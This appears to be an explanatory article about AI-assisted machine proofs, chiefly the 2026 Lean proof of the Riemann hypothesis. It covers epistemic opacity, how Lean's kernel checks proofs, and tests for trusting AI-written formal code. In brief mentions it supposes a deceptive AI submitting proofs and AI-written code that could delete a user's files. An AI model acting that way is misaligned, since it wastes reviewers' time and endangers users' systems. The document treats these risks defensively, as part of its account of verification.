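# Machine testing, proof and probability for hypotheses too complex for people to follow

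## What does it mean for a hypothesis to be too complex for people to follow?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof, which he made with Anthropic's model Claude, is 17 million lines of code, and no person has read all of it. Mathematicians accepted it anyway: one day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the software that checked it, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof are correct.

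A hypothesis is a statement, mathematical or about the world, whose truth is in question. For most of the history of science, people settled hypotheses by reasoning that one person or a small group together could follow from beginning to end. Computers now derive theorems, compare hypotheses with data and attach probabilities to them in ways that nobody can retrace, but people still have to decide which conclusions to believe. The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called this problem of evaluating methods that exceed human abilities the "anthropocentric predicament". He thought it would arise mainly in what he called the hybrid scenario, where machines do part of the science and people still have to use the results, unlike in a fully automated science.

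### Proving, testing and assigning a probability

To prove a hypothesis is to derive it from axioms, the statements that mathematicians take as starting points, by steps that never lead from truth to falsehood. For example, two even numbers always add up to an even number, because they can be written as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers, and their sum is 2(a + b). A proof rules out every exception without anyone having to test cases, provided that the axioms hold, no step is faulty and the theorem as written is the one its author meant. Proof is mostly confined to mathematics, because we have no axioms for how the world works.

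Testing a hypothesis means working out what we should observe if it were true, then checking whether we observe it. Suppose the hypothesis is that a coin is fair. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses about 3% of the time, so someone who calls a coin crooked whenever that happens will be wrong about three in every hundred fair coins. That 3% is the procedure's error rate on fair coins, not the probability that a particular coin is fair.

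A hypothesis can also pass many tests and still fail in an untested case. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. For the same reason, mathematicians still wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis after computers had confirmed it in more than 12 trillion cases, a count given in *Levent Alpöge’s AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026). Physicists usually have to rely on tests. Malone’s *AI’s black box problem* describes a search by the ATLAS collaboration at the particle physics laboratory CERN, one of a family of searches in which algorithms learn what ordinary particle collisions look like and flag unusual ones. In 2024 ATLAS reported no significant deviation from the Standard Model, the prevailing theory of particles, though a later search could still refute the theory.

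Assigning a probability to a hypothesis means stating how likely it is, given what one knows so far. Suppose one coin in ten in a box is crooked and lands heads 60% of the time, and the rest are fair. Someone draws a coin, tosses it 100 times and gets exactly 60 heads. A crooked coin is about 7.5 times as likely as a fair one to produce that result, but fair coins are nine times as common in the box, so the probability that this coin is crooked is about 45%. The tester in the earlier example would have called it crooked. Both conclusions are correctly reasoned, but they answer different questions. The 45% depends on the starting figure of one in ten, and no single outcome can show it to be wrong. Checking it takes a long record of forecasts, in which about 45% of the hypotheses that a forecaster puts at 45% should turn out true.

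### Length, scatter and missing concepts

The most obvious obstacle to following a derivation is its length. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts Alpöge's proof at about 60,000 pages, which would take more than sixteen years to read at ten pages a day. Some of that length may be an accident of how Alpöge produced it, since he expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

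In other cases nobody could reduce the complexity. Logicians have long known that, in any fixed system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, some short theorems have only very long proofs. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software maker Stephen Wolfram claims much more broadly that many systems, in nature as well as in mathematics, are "computationally irreducible", meaning that nobody can find out what they will do without running through every step. He holds that science has succeeded by keeping to the areas where shortcuts exist. How much of nature is irreducible is still conjecture.

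Sometimes each piece of evidence is easy to read, but the pieces are scattered across too many places. Samuel Arbesman gave an example in a 2013 essay for Slate. One paper shows that A implies B, another shows that B implies C, and nobody has read both, so nobody knows that A implies C until a computer program combines them. The information scientist Don Swanson had been finding links of this sort between medical papers since the 1980s. A program that finds such links needs a knowledge base, meaning a large store of findings, data or theorems that a machine can search and combine. A collection of journal articles can serve as one, and so can Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in code, which is the only outside library that Alpöge's proof uses directly.

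Evidence can be spread across many variables as well as many papers. In *Summa Technologiae*, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1964) observed that a skier's brain regulates perhaps hundreds or thousands of variables on the way down a slope without the skier attending to them. People do badly when they have to weigh many variables together consciously, and Lem thought this was why they predicted societies and the weather so poorly. He doubted that teamwork would solve the problem, because even when scientists collaborate, one person eventually has to formulate the solution, and that person can't hold more in mind than anyone else. Weather forecasts have improved greatly since he wrote, mostly because of computer models.

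The remaining obstacle is a lack of concepts. Humphreys borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which someone who tracked every molecule in a glass of water would have a mountain of computer tape but wouldn't know where in it to look for turbulence or temperature. The problem is mild for water because people already had the concept of temperature. But in some simulations, new large-scale patterns appear only when the program runs, and scientists then have to invent descriptions for them. Humphreys also asks how far people could grasp categories that did not originate with people, but leaves the question open.

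Lem thought that physics had already partly moved in this direction. He wrote that it makes no sense to ask what the "pseudoscalar couplings" in theories of nuclear forces really are. A physicist performs certain operations on paper, gets a number, and finds the needle of an instrument pointing at it.

These obstacles call for different kinds of help. A long derivation needs to be shortened or checked by a machine. When the pieces of a finding are scattered, putting them side by side is often enough, and Arbesman remarks that people readily grasp such a finding when a computer shows it to them. When people lack the necessary concepts, someone has to teach them, with no guarantee that they will learn. A single hypothesis can present all of these difficulties at once.

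### Checking, following and understanding

A person can check a claim, or follow every step of its derivation, without understanding why it is true. Anyone with a calculator can check that 8,051 is not prime by multiplying 83 by 97. A reader could also follow somebody's trial divisions by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, until 83 leaves no remainder, and still have little idea why the number splits where it does. Understanding comes from noticing that 8,051 is 90² − 7², and that a difference of two squares always factors, here into 90 − 7 and 90 + 7. Someone who has seen that can also produce other examples.

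With larger results, too, a person can have one of the three without the others. Students regularly follow a proof line by line without seeing the point of it, and a good mathematician can see why a theorem ought to hold and still miss a false step in the argument. In the Riemann case, people have the check and very little else. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge published no paper with the code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certificate by saying they looked forward to work that would explain the new ideas in the proof.

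People disagree about how much is missing when they have checked a result but don't understand it. The theoretical physicist David Sutherland told Malone that reproducibility matters more to him than interpretability, which amounts to putting checking ahead of understanding. Many mathematicians would put understanding first, and philosophers dispute whether such a result counts as knowledge.

### Epistemic opacity

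Reasoning that a person can't fully follow is called epistemically opaque. On Humphreys's standard definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that matter for whether the result is justified. Not knowing one of these elements is enough. Opacity is relative to the person and the time, so a proof that is opaque to a student in October can be transparent to her by June.

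Humphreys added a stronger form of opacity. A process is *essentially* opaque to people if they cannot, by nature, know all the relevant elements. He held that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

The Riemann proof may not meet the stronger condition. People can inspect every line of it, and a large team might get through the 60,000 pages in a decade. But at present the proof is certainly opaque to everybody. Humphreys also grants that if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that now need a simulation, the opacity would disappear. So opacity is a property of a derivation, not of the hypothesis. Calling a hypothesis too complex to follow means that nobody has yet found a derivation of it that people can follow, and only sometimes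 that none exists.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds the definition of opacity unclear about what counts as a relevant element. If the elements are large chunks of a computation, there are few enough for a scientist to know them all, so the process is not opaque. If they are single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant.

One repaired definition, which Beisbart credits to Durán and Formanek, calls a process of justification opaque when nobody can check it by hand. It draws on the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko's older idea that a proof is surveyable if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand. The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours suffice for any flat map, is not surveyable because a computer had to examine more than a thousand configurations. Beisbart considers the repaired definition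 too narrow because it leaves out understanding. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise. This has the practical advantage of letting people compare how opaque two methods are. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) objects that these accounts usually attribute opacity to people's limitations, either a lack of skill or the limits of being human, whereas some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from anyone's limitations.

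A contributor to the blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out that opacity in Humphreys's sense is old. People have always relied on their brains without seeing how brains work, and for centuries scholars used the word "sympathy" for mechanisms whose beginning and end they could see but whose middle they could not. That seems right. Science has long studied opaque processes, but now part of the scientific argument is itself opaque. Humphreys dates this change to the 1940s, when scientists began using machines to work out what their own theories implied.

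### Early statements of the prospect

Lem predicted much of this in 1964. He wrote that no living person understood all the devices of modern civilisation, but that society as a whole did, because somebody knew the design of each one. He expected cybernetics, then the young science of control and feedback, to change this. Engineers would build "black boxes" whose workings nobody understood, not even the designer, and would judge them by their outputs.

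Lem then applied the idea to science under the name "information farming". The farm would gather facts, generalise from them and test each generalisation on fresh facts before passing it on to experts. In his sketch, large synthetic molecules grow in step with some phenomenon, and a "sieve" removes those whose growth fails to match what the phenomenon does next. A second generation of molecules then models the first while leaving out some variables, and those that still predict correctly embody a theory. Nobody has made this chemistry work, but people now train and select statistical models in a similar way, producing many candidates and keeping those that predict well. Lem was more hopeful about the last stage, in which the theory would be translated into a language that people understand.

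BACON, a discovery system of the 1970s and 1980s, looked for simple numerical laws relating two variables, using only rules that people had written. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) contrasts such systems with present-day AI and lists epistemic opacity among the shortcomings of present-day AI.

Ted Chiang's one-page story in *Nature*, "Catching crumbs from the table" (2000), imagines human scientists who have been left behind. It is written as a journal editorial, 25 years after the last submission of original research. The superior scientists are "metahumans" rather than computers. Their brains were altered by gene therapy before birth, and they share findings by "digital neural transfer". Human journals print translations that baffle even their most brilliant readers. Human scientists have turned to interpretation by deciphering metahuman papers, taking metahuman devices apart to learn the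 physics, and pointing detectors at metahuman laboratories. Chiang's editorialist insists that this is still science, and mentions experiments that have confirmed one decipherment. The story comes closer than the other early statements to the situation after the Riemann proof, in which the result is settled and people are left to find out what is in it.

Arbesman gave two examples in Slate in 2013. One was Eureqa, a program that searches data for equations and had found some that fitted well but that no one really understood. The other was theorems whose computer proofs no single person fully grasped. The mathematician Steven Strogatz had suggested that such cases might mark an "end of insight", after several centuries in which discovery and explanation went together. Arbesman was not much troubled. He thought people could use what they did not understand, keep looking for more readable versions,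 and take a parent's pride in the machines. But his two examples do not deserve equal confidence. A correct proof covers every case of its theorem whether or not anyone understands it, while an equation that fits the data may fail on the next measurement, and a user who does not know why it works has little way of telling when it will fail.

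## Which results have machines established that nobody has read through?

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. It was the first time mathematicians had to decide whether to accept a famous result whose proof nobody could read in full. Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest one. They listed more than a thousand small clusters of countries and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. A computer then checked, for each cluster, that shrinking it would give a smaller map whose four-colouring could be turned into a four-colouring of the original. The smallest map that needs five colours could therefore be coloured with four, which is a contradiction, so no such map exists.

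The computer part took over a thousand hours of machine time, and other people repeated it with different programs on different computers. The argument that the list was complete filled more than 400 pages of microfiche and had to be checked by hand. Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, had got through about 40% of this hand-checked part by 1981, when he reported a serious mistake in it, which Appel and Haken repaired. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues wrote a new proof along the same lines with only 633 clusters. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a version in a proof assistant, software in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs so that a computer can check every step.

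Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture was harder to referee. The conjecture, from 1611, says that no way of packing equal balls fills more of space than the greengrocer's pyramid, which fills about 74%. Hales reduced the infinitely many possible packings to several thousand patterns of balls around a central one, and his computer ruled out the alternatives by solving about 100,000 optimisation problems. He submitted roughly 300 pages of text with three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees, who reported after about four years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. The journal published it in 2005. Hales wanted more certainty, so he started a project to write the whole proof in proof assistants. The project finished in 2014 and corrected some mistakes in the original. Hales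 published the result with 21 co-authors.

Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek (2016) produced a proof too large for referees to attempt to read. They asked whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all get the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for those up to 7,825. There are more than 10^2,300 ways to colour that many numbers, so no computer could try them one by one. Using symmetries, they split the problem into about a million pieces. A supercomputer settled these in two days with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold together. The proof of this "Boolean Pythagorean triples" theorem takes up about 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it. Heule later produced a proof ten times larger, about two petabytes, for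 a similar problem about sums.

In all of these proofs, people devised the strategy and could explain it in an ordinary paper. The part nobody has read is routine work of a kind people understand well.

### OpenAI's releases of October 2026

AI systems have since begun to find the arguments as well. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once in October 2026, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the proof assistant Lean. Around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, though the code does not always cover the paper's main theorem. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, gives the total as 706 significant results and reports that mathematicians now call the release "The Drop".

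Mathematicians have not accepted the release as a whole. A paper can be withdrawn only after somebody finds a fault in it, and by mid-November three had been withdrawn because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). None of the three had Lean code. Three is only a lower bound on the number of faulty papers among the 400 or so without code, because so few people have had time to read them. Even among the papers with code, there were many for which nobody had yet done the tests that would justify trusting them, according to Xena.

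On 26 October OpenAI released its most prominent result that month, a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. Physicists have used this theory for decades to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force, without a proof that its equations define anything mathematically. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) includes the committee's complaint that earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit, which a proof checker does not assess. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) covers the result's reception among physicists. The result is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The other half, a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a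 mass above zero, was still open in late November.

### The Riemann hypothesis and its proof

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, introduces through a sum that anyone can start by hand:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

At s = 2, for example, the total is about 1.645. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler noticed that a product with one factor for each prime gives the same value:

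ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …

This works because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, and it means facts about ζ are also facts about the primes. The sum is finite only when s is greater than 1, but Bernhard Riemann extended the function to all other complex numbers except 1 itself. (A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, so one can picture it as a point in a plane.) The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also has infinitely many other zeros, all with a real part between 0 and 1, and Riemann's hypothesis was that their real part is always 1/2.

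The positions of the zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below one million, which is 130 more than the actual count of 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to, which is 1,000 for a million. A single zero off the line would repeatedly make the error larger than that. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", and the conclusions of all these results are now theorems.

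On 20 November, Alpöge released a four-page note and an archive of Lean code. According to Maier, the archive contains 175,187 files with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Williams thinks it is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) exported the proof in the raw form that checking programs use, which came to about 62 gigabytes. Several independent checking programs accepted it. The archive also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of ζ that control, for example, how many primes end in 7.

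In the note, Alpöge wrote that he and Claude had drafted a paper, but that it ran to more than 250,000 pages and it would be inappropriate to post a "massive unreadable travesty of 'slop'". Three days later he admitted on X that this figure was a joke. Landymore reports that the real length was 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge had deliberately made the Lean version long because he found big numbers funny and couldn't produce anything readable anyway. His reason for withholding the draft still applies, since hardly anyone would read 60,000 pages either. But people had already wrongly repeated the larger number as a measure of how deep the proof was. According to Maier, Alpöge also wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, so at that time nobody could explain it from beginning to end.

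### The idea of the proof

Alpöge's note describes the mathematics only in fragments, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main ones. The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's late-1960s argument for an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis that concerns curves over finite number systems. The task there is to show that a curve doesn't have too many points. Stepanov built a function that is zero many times over at each of these points, as x³ is zero three times at x = 0. Such a function can have only a limited number of zeros, counted with their repetitions, so the curve can't have too many points.

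Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero, because mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating and nobody knows what it would mean to differentiate the number 12. To get round this, Claude used theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. A chain of them can serve the purpose that repetition served for Stepanov. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. Each extra lift strengthens the final bound, but the errors grow with the square of the number of lifts, and the two effects balance at around √X lifts.

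*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas, sets out how the hypothesis follows. The arithmetic part, which uses the theta lifts, shows that a certain weighted sum over the primes up to x stays below roughly √x over long stretches of x. Analysis then shows that a zero with a real part above 1/2 would push the sum over that limit somewhere in those stretches, so no such zero exists. The zeta function also has a mirror symmetry that pairs each zero whose real part is below 1/2 with one whose real part is above it, so there are no zeros below 1/2 either. Mathematicians understand these last two steps well. All the difficulty is in the arithmetic estimate, which draws on large parts of modern number theory. After seeing an AI-made breakdown of the code, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio remarked that it contained basically everything his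 field had produced in 50 years.

### A five-page counterexample

Machine proofs can be short. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes the result. An operator moves the points of a space around while respecting addition and scaling. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions (at least two), every operator maps some line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians had wanted to know for decades whether, in the infinite-dimensional spaces of quantum mechanics, every bounded operator similarly maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the whole space and the origin alone. Claude's paper constructs an operator that doesn't. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal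 version passed proof checkers.

In the 1970s the Swedish mathematician Per Enflo found a counterexample to the same question for a wider class of spaces. He submitted the full paper, about 100 pages long, in 1981. It was so difficult that the journal did not publish it until 1987.

### Why some proofs are so long

A proof may be long because it goes through many cases, because nobody has tidied it, or because the theorem has no short proof. The reason greatly affects whether people will ever be able to follow it.

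The four-colour, Kepler and Pythagorean triples proofs are long because they have many cases, but those cases may be avoidable. Robertson and his colleagues, for instance, got rid of more than half of Appel and Haken's clusters. In fifty years nobody has found a proof of the four-colour theorem that needs no computer, but somebody may still find one, since nobody has shown that such a proof is impossible.

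A related problem, due to Paul Erdős, concerns sequences of +1s and −1s and the running totals of their terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on. In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa used a SAT solver to prove that in every such sequence of 1,161 terms, some choice of d makes the running total reach 3 or −3. Their proof took 13 gigabytes, later cut to 850 megabytes. A year later Terence Tao proved Erdős's full conjecture, that there is no limit to how large these totals get in an infinite sequence, in a paper of ordinary length. People can follow Tao's argument, but it doesn't give the number 1,161, which still rests on the computer's check of cases. The number 7,825 may well keep depending on such a check too, even if someone finds a readable proof of the general fact behind it.

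The Riemann proof was long mostly because nobody had tidied it, though an early attempt to shorten it might have suggested that most of the length was unavoidable. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, says that volunteers tried to shrink the code by deleting everything the final theorem did not use. They could remove at most about 8%, and their trimmed version never compiled. They also found that the final argument itself took up only 6.6% of the code. The rest built the tools for it, including whole established theories that Lean's library lacked.

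Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. The whole rewrite, including its tools, is shorter than the original's final argument alone, which took up 6.6% of 17 million lines, or more than a million. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the short version also passed all his checks. Jay estimates that it corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but he scaled down from a figure of 250,000 pages that turned out to be a joke. Starting from 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 300, which is probably too low because compact code packs more into each line.

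Claude had earlier written a proof of similar length for a theorem that people already understood, Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles's proof, completed with Richard Taylor's help, appeared in 1995 in about 130 pages, though it relies on a large earlier literature. Claude's translation of a proof of the theorem into Lean had 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, by Anthropic's count. The number of lines in a machine's first draft is therefore a poor measure of how hard the theorem is.

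Most theorems known to have no short proof were built by logicians for that purpose. Kurt Gödel showed how to write, for any number N, a statement of arithmetic that amounts to "this statement has no proof in arithmetic shorter than N symbols". If it had such a proof, it would be false, so the statement is true if arithmetic is consistent. Arithmetic can also prove it, by listing every shorter string of symbols and checking that none of them is a proof, but that takes more than N symbols. Anyone can follow the reasoning in this paragraph, but it assumes that arithmetic is consistent, which goes beyond arithmetic's own axioms. The length of the shortest proof therefore depends on which axioms are allowed. Harvey Friedman later found more natural examples about trees. Nobody has shown that any of the theorems in this section lacks a short proof, and the rewritten proof of the Riemann hypothesis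 shows that the original did not need to be so long.

Mathematicians also have a long record of shortening each other's proofs. In 1905 Emanuel Lasker took 98 pages to prove a theorem in algebra that textbooks now prove in less than one. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka took 216 pages to prove that the singular points of certain geometric shapes can be smoothed out, and the proof now takes 10 or 20. In each case mathematicians first had to understand the original. Sernau's group and Claude did much of the shortening of the Riemann proof before anyone fully understood it, so its 76,000 lines may still be hard to read. But people wrote and reviewed most of Mathlib, which is around thirty times as long. Sernau's group also posted a second edition for readers, with 300,000 lines of code plus documentation and navigation guides.

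### Attempts to explain the Riemann proof

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, put a 164-page guide online the day after the release and expanded it to 265 pages a day later. He wrote it with Claude and two other AI systems, in the style of classical number theory. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, but doesn't prove that inequality. Rubinstein says the guide reduces it to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of them proved outright, and takes some of what it needs from the Lean code. The guide explains why the inequality matters, but its readers still have to trust the machine that the inequality holds.

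On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) appeared the next day, with a short derivation that builds on Rubinstein's guide and the 76,000-line version. Holtz starts from an average over inert primes, which stay prime in a larger number system. (If one allows the square root of −1, for instance, 7 stays prime, but 5 factors into (2 + i)(2 − i).) She shows that the average's values at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on are enough to detect any zero off the line. She also restates the remaining arithmetic estimate in a simpler setting, but she does not derive the bound it needs.

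So both explanations stop at the arithmetic estimate, the step the atlas identifies as difficult. Alessandro Maria Masullo has been working on a different proof without AI. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says his 940-page manuscript is far from ready and has a number of problems.

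## How can people check a proof they cannot read?

Nobody can yet explain the hardest part of the Riemann proof, so mathematicians' confidence in it rests on software that checked every step. This is a better basis than it may sound, because checking a proof is much easier than finding or understanding one. A proof assistant checks a proof by comparing expressions according to a short list of rules. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, calls a proof formal when somebody, in practice a computer, has checked it exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. His formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took people about 20 work-years, whereas AI systems now write much longer formal proofs in days.

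### How a proof assistant works

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, gives every expression a type, meaning the kind of thing it stands for. The number 3 has the type "natural number", and the function that doubles a number has the type "natural number → natural number". Many programming languages use types to catch mistakes. If a programmer applies the doubling function to a surname, the types don't fit and the program won't compile. Lean uses the same mechanism for logic by treating a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as an expression of that type.

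Let A be the statement "n is divisible by 4" and B the statement "n is even". A proof of "A implies B" is then a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose h is such a function and a is a proof of A. Applying h to a gives a proof of B, which Lean users write as h a. The whole theorem takes one line:

`theorem tiny (A B : Prop) (h : A → B) (a : A) : B := h a`

Everything before the sign := is the formal statement, the theorem in the proof assistant's own language. "Prop" is Lean's name for the type of all statements, so the theorem means that for any statements A and B, given a proof h that A implies B and a proof a of A, B holds. The proof, h a, comes after the sign.

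The kernel is a small program inside Lean that accepts or rejects each proof. It looks up the type of h, which is A → B, and the type of a, which is A, then compares the type of a with the left-hand side of the arrow. They match, so h a has the type B, as the statement requires, and the kernel accepts the proof. It would reject h c, where c proves some other statement C, because the types would not match, and it would reject a h because a is not a function. These checks don't depend on what "divisible" or "even" mean.

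Statements about all numbers work the same way. A proof of "for every n, if n is divisible by 4, then n is even" is a function that takes a number first. If g is such a proof, then g 12 proves "if 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even", and applying g 12 to a proof that 12 is divisible by 4 gives a proof that 12 is even. Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* sets out the core of Lean's logic in thirteen rules, and a single rule covers both this example and h a. Another rule leaves room for extensions, the most important of which is inductive types. People define an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. Every natural number, for instance, is either 0 or one more than another natural number.

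Mathematicians rarely write long proof expressions themselves. They use commands called tactics, such as "simplify this" or "argue by induction", and each tactic is a program that tries to build the expression. An AI system can write either the tactics or the expression itself. Because the kernel checks the finished expression, a faulty tactic or a deceptive AI can waste people's time but can't get a false theorem accepted if the kernel has no bugs. In slides about Lean, de Moura (2025) concluded that users don't need to trust their automation.

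### Longer proofs, same checker

The kernel checks a body of code one theorem at a time. Once it has accepted a theorem, it uses only the theorem's statement and never goes back to the proof. A step near the end of a long proof is therefore no harder to check than one near the beginning. Human referees usually try to understand the argument as a whole, which they can't do for 60,000 pages.

A longer proof takes more computing time to check, but people don't have to trust a larger program. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that a checker named con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight parallel threads. Con-leche applied the same rules to the 17-million-line Riemann proof, which took about sixteen times as much processor time, though this comparison is rough because the machines differed.

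Computing time and memory eventually run out. De Moura mentions one collection of Lean code with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the present way of running independent checkers won't scale that far. Lean's developers want those checkers to work incrementally, so that a small change to a library doesn't require rechecking all of it.

### Buzzard's four questions

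"Lean accepted it" can mean several different things, and some of them are worth little. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who writes the Xena blog, has set out four questions for people to answer before they believe a theorem on the strength of Lean code, particularly code that AI wrote:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem people have in mind?
2. Does the code compile?
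3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

Question 1 needs human judgement because it concerns what people mean, and formal statements are sometimes wrong. Mathlib makes the question easier to answer because experts have already examined its definitions. Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started the library in 2017, and by Hales's count it now has nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and more than 700 contributors.

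In question 2, compiling means that Lean runs all the tactics, builds the full expressions and passes them to the kernel. This can take a lot of time and memory. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, its system produced 13 million lines of code in 11 days, and the company asked Buzzard to look at them. He put the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of his computer, because AI-written code could in principle delete his files, and he soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. The company then gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there. It took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, according to Xena Project's *FLT* (2026).

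Buzzard learned almost nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem from this, since he was already 99.9% sure that the existing proof was right. But the code shows how little of a formal proof people have to read. Justin Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the papers it follows. Some intermediate results covered only the special curves that the proof needs, and others used different definitions from the papers. These differences matter to historians and to anyone who wants to reuse the results, but they can't make the final theorem wrong, because the kernel would have rejected any step that relied on a result too weak to support it.

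Successful compilation doesn't settle questions 3 and 4. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells authors to check that the build includes the file with the main theorem, because a project can compile without errors even if Lean never checks that file. An author can also leave a gap in a proof by writing the word "sorry", and Lean treats the missing claim as an axiom. Lean's editor shows blue ticks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted it, but according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the ticks appear even when the theorem depends on an earlier one with such a gap. A one-line command reveals these gaps by listing every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or indirectly.

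The same command exposed a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long. The security firm Trail of Bits had found a Lean function whose logical definition disagreed with its compiled code, as described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The function cuts a piece out of a text. For a piece at an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty text, while the compiled code gave the entire original. Combining the two results produced a proof that an empty text is not empty.

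One can prove anything from a contradiction. Suppose a statement P is both true and false. Then "P or Fermat's Last Theorem" is true because P is true, and since P is also false, Fermat's Last Theorem must be true.

Lean's kernel worked correctly, but the fake proof still got its blue ticks because it relied on trusting the compiled code's answer. Lean records that trust as an extra axiom, so the proof had four entries in its list of axioms, where an ordinary proof has at most three.

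### The check of the Riemann proof

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to run most of Buzzard's tests on the Riemann proof within hours of its release. All 175,187 modules (files of Lean code) compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on 20 November. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files he had used matched the official ones byte for byte. This check mattered because the name "RiemannHypothesis" could have stood for something trivial in an altered copy of Mathlib.

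The main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another, a form of the axiom of choice, lets mathematicians pick a member of any non-empty type. The third lets them treat related objects as the same thing, as they do with 1/2 and 2/4. Sutherland compiled the proof with Lean 4.33.1, which still contained the flaw that Trail of Bits exploited, but the proof cannot have relied on that flaw, because its main theorems use only these three axioms.

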